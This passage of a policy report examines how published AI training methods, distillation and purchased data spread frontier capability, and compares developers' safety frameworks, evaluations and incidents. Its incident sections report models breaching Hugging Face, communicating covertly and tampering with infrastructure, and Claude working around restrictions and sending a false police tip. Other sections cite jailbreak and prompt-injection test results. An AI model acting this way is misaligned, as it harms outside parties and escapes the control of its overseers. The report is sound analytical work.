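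Developers who lose access to one teacher model also tend to switch to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that when the company released a new model during a MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected its effort within 24 hours. Some developers buy saved conversations from resellers, a practice that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop than direct extraction.

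### Open-weight models as teachers

A developer that downloads an open-weight model can use it directly or as a teacher for training another model, and nobody can revoke that access. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the developer can train the student model on the teacher's internal activations or full output probabilities, not just its text. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind two leading open projects found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and a smaller model was sometimes a better teacher.

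Open weights can also pass on what their developer learned from another developer's models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western laboratory that could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi but was prohibited from using GPT or Claude in the same way. If Kimi contains skills distilled from American models, those skills have now reached a third developer without any of the three publishing a recipe.

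A developer that receives a model's weights still lacks the pretraining data and an account of how to build a stronger model. A published recipe makes the weights more useful by showing how to train them further. ByteDance's team, for example, applied DeepSeek's method to an Alibaba model.

### Purchased training data

American companies such as Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write training examples. They also build reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings in which a model attempts a task and the result is scored by a program or against a grading guide. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) objects that the US government restricts chip sales to China but ignores sales of training data and environments. Dagher cites an industry analysis that attributed much of the improvement in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking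 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 to purchased environments.

The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, summarising an August 2026 *Forbes* report, puts spending by the six largest Chinese laboratories at roughly $500 million a year. That figure is weak because it came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Among individual sellers, AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and Mercor took about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) puts Mercor's revenue for half a year at $614 million, so its Chinese sales were probably under $12 million that quarter. Mercor also sells to newer American laboratories, such as Reflection AI.

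Of these routes, buying data probably benefits the most from a published recipe. A purchased environment supplies tasks and a way to score them, but the buyer also needs a training algorithm that uses the scores to improve the model, and the R1 and DAPO papers describe one. Conversely, neither paper is much use for teaching a model accountancy unless the developer has accounting tasks with reliable checks.

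China has few good domestic sellers, according to Interconnected, whose author met a team that had tried local vendors and found the quality poor. Beren expects Chinese companies to build a domestic industry quickly if they need one, since the country has plenty of experts.

### Hiring and theft

Hiring gives a developer tacit knowledge that isn't in papers or in the model answers used for distillation. The new employee can't bring the former employer's chips, and can't lawfully bring its code or data. Companies seldom reveal what a recruit taught them, so this route leaves little public evidence, even in prominent cases such as Meta's hiring before Muse Spark. A published recipe gives rivals less reason to hire someone for a method, but people who have used the method can still help them avoid mistakes.

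A thief who steals a model's weights has a finished model, and one who steals code and internal documents may have a more complete recipe than any paper provides. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Using a stolen recipe still requires chips and skilled staff. Publication adds little for someone who already has the full recipe, but it may help a thief understand incomplete files.

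Data suppliers are another weak point. In March 2026 a hacking group claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code. The data was reportedly on sale for $1 million, and Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* points out that Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, reportedly fearing that the breach had exposed how laboratories develop their models. What the hackers obtained is unclear. A laboratory that stops publishing its methods still reveals part of them when it sends detailed data orders to outside firms.

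### How much of the spread publication explains

Nobody can reliably say what percentage of a developer's capability comes from published methods, partly because the different routes to capability strengthen one another. Suppose a developer's model would score 50 on some test with neither distilled data nor a published recipe, 55 with either one, and 80 with both. Removing either one would eliminate 25 of the 30 points gained. By that measure, each is responsible for five-sixths of the gain, and the two shares add up to about 167%.

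How much of the spread published recipes explain also depends on who published them. Older American papers, including those on the transformer and PPO, underlie nearly everything followers do, but no laboratory can withdraw them. The leading American laboratories have published much less since then, and Chinese developers have still stayed close behind, so recent American recipes probably explain only a small part of the spread. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot published many of the detailed recipes that followers can now use. Their papers may explain a good deal more, especially for developers that already have chips and a strong base model, but secrecy at American laboratories would not have prevented their publication.

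A better estimate would require training the same base model with and without distilled data, and with and without the published methods, while holding compute fixed. The companies best placed to run that comparison would have to reveal how much they copied.

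## Which developers are added and how careful they are

A frontier training run takes so many chips that the public already knows most of the developers a published training method could bring to the frontier. Outsiders can partly judge how careful these developers are from what they publish, how their models perform in tests, and what has gone wrong with them.

### Developers at and near the frontier

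In November 2026 the three highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis's general index came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI also train large general-purpose models. The closest Chinese followers include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and ByteDance. These companies already know how to build strong models, and several publish much of what they know. Moonshot and Z.ai, at least, are short of chips. A better method would help them get more out of their chips, so it would mainly change how soon they reach a given capability.

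Amazon fits the argument better, because it has plenty of chips and money but still trails. It released its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Missing know-how may explain part of the difference, but Ergo also ran at a tenth of the cost, so Amazon may have traded some ability for a lower price.

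Smaller Western developers have less room for failed experiments, so they benefit more from a recipe that lets them skip some. France's Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026, and Canada's Cohere and the American start-up Reflection AI also train models. In the Gulf, Abu Dhabi has the AI company G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre that makes the Falcon models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. The Gulf programmes can probably buy chips faster than they can build an experienced team, so they might gain the most from a detailed recipe.

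Military programmes are the hardest to count, because a military that decided to train its own frontier model in secret would not appear on any public list. The public record mostly shows armed forces using commercial models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

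### How far open-weight models trail

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models and compares them with earlier American ones. It combines many test results into one scale, on which 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result for DeepSeek's largest V4 model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June 2026 that was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

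Two estimates are more recent. Epoch AI measured the gap in cybersecurity in October 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the writer Sebastian Raschka calculated the general gap from Artificial Analysis's scores.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, June 2026, cybersecurity only | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
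| Epoch AI, October 2026, cybersecurity only | best available | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | about 6 |

These estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap shrank from eight months to three. The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of test, as four of CAISI's results (in %) illustrate.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
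|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Olympiad science (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The Chinese models almost match the American ones in school mathematics, where all the models score near the maximum. On PortBench, a coding test, they score little more than half as much as the American models. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so no developer can have trained on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Estimates based on public tests may therefore make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

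All these estimates also compare publicly available models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so the gap to the real frontier is larger. Even so, a gap of three to eight months is short when considering whether to withhold recipes. If a dangerous capability appears at a leading company, the most advanced followers may have it within a year, and how cautious they are will matter from then on.

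### What safety frameworks promise

The easiest sign of caution to check is whether a developer has published a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks available in December 2025. Ten came from North American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere and Magic. The other two came from Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and none came from mainland China.

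Several developers that might reach the frontier using published recipes, including Amazon, Cohere and G42, had made written commitments, but the frameworks that contain such commitments differ. Eleven include measures to protect model weights from theft, and nine set conditions for halting a release. Eight, not including Amazon's or Cohere's, set conditions for halting development. This commitment matters most here because a fatal error could happen before any release.

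Many of the promises concern misuse, so a company can have a detailed framework that barely addresses loss of control. In METR's comparison, G42's framework covers biological threats and cyberattacks, and Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Neither listed loss of control, or AI systems that automate AI research, as a threat. Naver's and xAI's frameworks did include loss of control, and Meta has since added provisions on it, according to the Future of Life Institute.

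In its index, current as of June 3, 2026, the institute found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and called on Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and Mistral were among the sixteen companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks.

### Grades for nine companies

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. The table shows each company's overall grade, its score out of 4.3, and its grades in four of the areas. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of very advanced systems.

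| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F | F |
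| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The three leading companies get the three best grades, which supports the premise that some added developers would be less careful. Nationality is a poor guide to how careful a developer is, though, because the three companies with failing grades are American, Chinese and French.

The ranking partly rewards openness. Only five companies answered the survey, and they have the five highest scores. A company that tests its models carefully but says nothing about it would score badly. Some indicators, such as user privacy and watermarks on AI-generated content, also have little to do with a fatal error. In the area of current harms, where scores depend more on how models behave in standard tests, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta.

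The existential safety grades are the most relevant to a fatal error, and they are poor for every developer. The reviewers called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. By these grades, the leaders are more careful than the followers, but not careful enough to make a fatal error of their own unlikely.

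### Chinese frameworks and safety research

Some Chinese developers address safety despite lacking company frameworks. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, or pursuing aims the developer did not intend. It found that Z.ai had built some safety research into its products and had some protection against threats from models used inside the company. But it attributed both companies' ratings more to Chinese regulation than to their own initiative, and it described deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards highly advanced systems.

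Research institutes have gone further than the companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that covers loss of control as well as misuse. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. These lines closely resemble the thresholds in American frameworks, but a research institute's framework does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

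The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report from November, recommends similar precautions. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. It includes loss of control, deception and self-replication among catastrophic risks, but says the conditions that could trigger them are still poorly understood.

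Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the report, which states that it does not represent the position of any company. None of the listed contributors are from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Zeng Yi, a Beijing professor who co-led the work, was also one of the seven experts who graded companies for the American index. Chinese and Western specialists evidently agree on much of what a careful developer should do, but there is less evidence that the strongest Chinese developers do it.

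### Government tests of Chinese models

Tests of finished models give evidence that doesn't depend on what a company chooses to publish. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in security as well as performance. When requests used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they work on.

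GLM-5.2 did much better a year later. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and gave it 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, though attacks that a program adapted to the target model succeeded sooner against it than against American models. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. When CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in building software exploits, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused.

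CAISI's November 2025 evaluation found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested its successor, K3, in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments. In the first, K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and scored on how far it got towards a working attack. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the attack.

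| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit score | 24% | 32% | not given |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target program | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so K3's one success shows that it can attack small, weakly protected systems.

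These results are better evidence about misuse than about a fatal error. A laboratory whose model refuses dangerous requests can still lose control of a later one, and users can remove the safeguards from open weights anyway. The tests also can't show how Moonshot or DeepSeek supervises a model during training. They are indirectly relevant to accidents because a model that can break into a network on command might also do so without being asked. The American models are considerably more dangerous by this measure.

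Open-weight models have the advantage that outsiders can test them without the developer's permission. Testers of closed American models depend on the companies for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, over a connection shared with other testers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. Government access has improved somewhat. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports an agreement that lets CAISI examine the three companies' models before release.

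### Incidents at the leading companies

OpenAI came second in the index, and its models caused the most serious publicly known incident of this kind. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open-weight models, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models. The company went to the police without knowing who was responsible.

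Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had breached Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Other AI executives demanded more details. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the incident was unprecedented and that the company would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

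OpenAI published its findings on August 26, along with an investigation by METR. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses unauthorised communication through a message board that reappeared after the company wiped it, tampering with infrastructure, and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop. OpenAI had at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but its technical report attributed the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that a highly capable research model, used only internally, was mainly responsible.

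This was a small version of the accident that proponents of the argument fear. A developer's own system acted against other people's interests before any customer had access to it. The damage was limited and the companies contained it. But the accident happened at a leading developer with a published framework and an active testing programme. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems.

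Anthropic, first in the index, had similar trouble. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

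On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop promises to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from people with very different views of AI, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. It is a small exception to the Future of Life Institute's finding in July that no company was willing to slow down first.

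These incidents weaken the case that frontier AI would be handled safely if only today's leaders had it, but they don't show that the leaders are less careful than other developers. The leaders have the most capable models, use them heavily and publish investigations when something goes wrong. Chinese companies have no comparable public record of incidents, which could mean safer practice, weaker models, less monitoring or less disclosure.

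### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Two agreements in late 2026 set out what some developers are willing to promise. Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, after the first reports of models breaking into outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

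- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

France hosted the second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies. A later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

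| | White House Accord | Paris Call (later list) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | Independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
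| Control of models | Monitoring during training and use | Ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use |
| Cooperation | Regular meetings on standards | Shared alerts about serious cyber and AI control incidents |

The Accord is firmer about outside audits, while the Paris Call is more explicit about stopping a model inside the company, where the Hugging Face breach began. Neither has penalties. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the Paris text sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks a means of enforcement.

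Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the Accord. Several developers that better methods might bring closer to the frontier, including Mistral and Cohere, also signed the Paris Call, as did one Gulf government, Bahrain. No Chinese company signed either agreement, and neither did Amazon or G42. The agreements therefore cover today's leaders much better than the developers close behind them. Signing is also weak evidence of caution, since xAI signed the Accord a few months after receiving a failing grade.

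### What outsiders cannot see

Whether a company would stop a dangerous project depends partly on who has the authority to decide. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had a framework with numerical thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Alibaba had no framework but scored better overall than xAI, so ranking the two by whether they had a framework would have reversed their order.

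Government programmes are much harder to judge than companies. METR and the Future of Life Institute compare companies. The World Internet Conference report acknowledges that military AI brings serious risks but does not cover it, and the Paris text does not mention it. A military laboratory has no customers to reassure and good reasons to keep its test results secret. It might isolate its computers better than a company does, and it has no product launch to rush for. It might also accept more danger to keep up with an enemy. Outsiders have no published tests or incident reports to show whether a military laboratory is more or less careful than a company.

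Even a company that supplies a military may not know how the military uses its model. The Future of Life Institute recounts that reporters asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use broke none of the company's rules, because a human had made the final decision.

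## How the number of developers affects the chance of a fatal error

Each additional frontier developer is another that could make a fatal error. How much a new developer raises the total risk depends partly on how careful it is and partly on whether it would fail in situations where others have not.

### The chance of at least one fatal error

Suppose each of n developers has the same chance, p, of making a fatal error over some period, and that their errors are independent, so one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. Each avoids an error with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them fails is therefore:

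1 − (1 − p)^n

If the developers differ in their chance of making a fatal error, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 minus the product of their separate chances of avoiding it. Nobody has measured p, so the percentages below are only illustrations.

| Developers | Chance of at least one fatal error |
|---|---|
| Three at 1% | 3.0% |
| Four at 1% | 3.9% |
| Ten at 1% | 9.6% |
| Three at 1% and one at 10% | 12.7% |

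The chance of a fatal error can depend much more on how careful new developers are than on how many join. A fourth careful developer adds about one percentage point to that chance, while a careless one adds nearly ten. Ten or eleven careful newcomers would add as much risk as the careless one.

A newcomer raises the overall chance of a fatal error by its own chance of error multiplied by the chance that nobody else makes one. In the last row, that is 10% × 97%, or 9.7 percentage points. But if each of the three leaders had a 50% chance of a fatal error, there would already be an 87.5% chance that at least one would fail, and the same newcomer would add only 1.25 points. This formula therefore gives people who are very pessimistic about the leaders little reason to keep others out. Barnett and Scher are that pessimistic, but they worry about proliferation because more developers make a coordinated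 pause harder.

A developer can also take the same risk several times. If three developers each train five dangerous systems, with a 1% chance of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster is about 14%. A leader that trains such systems often may add more risk than a newcomer that trains one.

### Shared blind spots

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Developers use similar architectures and safety techniques, so one hidden flaw could affect several of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability. It tentatively concludes that many of the techniques would fail under the same conditions, though the techniques also differed noticeably.

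Dung and Mai considered a single system with several layers of protection. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%. Correlation increases the risk in this case because disaster requires every safeguard to fail.

One developer's failure is enough for disaster, so correlation between developers' failures lowers the total risk. If ten developers each have a 1% risk and would all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of at least one failure is 1%, compared with 9.6% if their failures were independent.

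Developers' risks are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is a 5% chance that everyone's safety method has the same hidden flaw. If it does, each developer has a 20% chance of a fatal error, and if it doesn't, none of them fails. Each developer's overall risk is still 1%, but the chance that at least one fails grows much more slowly with the number of developers than it would if their risks were independent.

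| Developers | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

If developers' errors are partly shared, the risk never exceeds 5%, however many developers join. This weakens the case against adding developers who work in the same way as the leaders. It weakens the case against adding a careless newcomer much less, because most of the newcomer's extra risk comes from its own shortcuts, such as skipping tests that the leaders run.

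The best measurements of shared errors concern the models themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

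Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who used language models to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the employers' choices had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none.

These results matter for safety because developers use models to check the work of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine leading models from seven families provided only about two independent votes' worth of information. But wrong answers on a test are very different from a laboratory losing control of a system. The amount of excess agreement also depends on how often one would expect independent models to agree, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that changing this baseline can drastically change the conclusion.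 For example, two models may choose the same especially tempting wrong answer without sharing a flaw.

Published recipes probably make developers' errors more alike, since a developer that copies a recipe may copy its flaws. In that case, ten copies of one design add less risk than ten original designs, but if the recipe has a serious flaw, more developers have it.

### Later entrants and lessons from accidents

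By the time a follower reaches a capability, the leaders may have used it for months without disaster, which is some evidence that it is safer than people feared. In the example of partly shared errors, if three developers use the capability without disaster, the probability of a hidden flaw falls from 5% to 2.6%, and the next developer's risk falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

The delay also gives other people time to prepare. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that society's defences depend on how long it takes malicious or irresponsible developers to get a dangerous capability after leading laboratories tell governments about it. Open-weight models trail by three to eight months, which may be enough time to fix known software flaws but is short for passing a law or building new institutions.

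Past success doesn't protect anyone from the next, more powerful system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that people might prevent misuse for some time, only for it to happen later, when the systems, institutions or people involved have changed. A follower that goes beyond what the leaders have tried also takes a new risk.

Accidents short of catastrophe can make later accidents less likely. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers an extreme response in which a developer withdraws all its AI systems after noticing that one has attempted something catastrophic by itself. The total risk is then roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer notices any.

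The same reasoning applies to a whole industry if every developer reacts to every other developer's accidents. Suppose each project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 9% chance of a visible failure that makes everyone stop. Ten projects in succession then carry a 6.5% risk of catastrophe, compared with 9.6% if developers continued after visible failures. However many projects follow, the risk can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

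Developers don't always learn even from their own mistakes. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before answering, and rewarding or penalising that reasoning during training can teach the model to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the system that calculated its rewards. The error also affected two other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of chains of thought during Opus 4.6's training. If Anthropic can repeat a mistake like this, a rival that reads about it later may make it too.

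A new developer can also make the others safer. If a fourth developer with a 1% risk discovered a safety technique that halved everyone's risk, the total would fall from 3.0% to 2.0%. So the number of developers alone doesn't determine which arrangement is safest. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* found it very unclear whether one project would be better than several, but tentatively guessed that one would be worse because it would concentrate power.

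### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning developer can cause a disaster by wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is worth the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this becomes more likely as more people can act alone.

In their model, N agents consider the same act, and any one of them could carry it out. They all want to act only if it would benefit the world, but none of them knows its true value, V*. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, d:

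estimate = V* + d

An agent acts if its own estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. When V* is negative, the chance that somebody goes ahead is:

1 − F(−V*)^N

F(−V*) is the chance that one agent's error is too small to make the harmful act look good. The formula is the same as the earlier one, with p replaced by 1 − F(−V*), the chance that an agent misjudges the act.

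The table assumes that the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Agents | Act with a true value of −1 | Act with a true value of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% |

The agents' estimates are correct on average, and the agents are not biased towards acting, but one overestimate is enough to cause a harmful act. A beneficial act also needs only one willing agent, so a few overcautious agents rarely prevent it.

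Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, made a mistake when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

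### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so, enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to do this is to share and discuss evidence before deciding. This is difficult when the dispute is about whether to release dangerous information, because the discussion may spread it.

Agents can also demand a higher estimate before they act. Suppose the true values of possible acts follow a standard normal distribution as well. A single agent should then act on any estimate above 0, but each of two agents should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above about 1. With a threshold of 1, four agents would carry out an act worth −1 only 9% of the time, compared with 50% at a threshold of 0. They would still carry out an act worth +1 about 94% of the time, so they would lose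 fairly little by being more cautious.

A third approach is to let the group decide, through a law, an existing institution or a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. They kept to the pause until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. National laws can prevent the curse within one country but recreate it between countries, because the most optimistic government is the most likely to allow the act. This is a problem for AI because several countries have capable developers.

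### Whether rational developers would correct for it

Perfectly rational agents who share a goal would not act on their own estimates alone. An agent's choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts. In that case, the others have probably seen evidence against the act, so the agent should trust its own favourable evidence less. But if everyone held back for this reason, their inaction would provide no information about their evidence. One consistent solution is for each agent to act on favourable evidence only some of the time, and less often as the group grows.

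*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which each agent sees a green or red light that is right 75% of the time. The table applies this example to 15 agents, assuming that good and bad acts are equally likely and that the possible gain equals the possible loss.

| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act does not happen |
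|---|---|---|
| Act on every green light | 99% | almost never |
| Act on about 15% of green lights | 43% | 18% |
| Take a majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational agents therefore avoid near-certain disaster but still do badly if they can't communicate. A vote works much better because it uses everyone's evidence.

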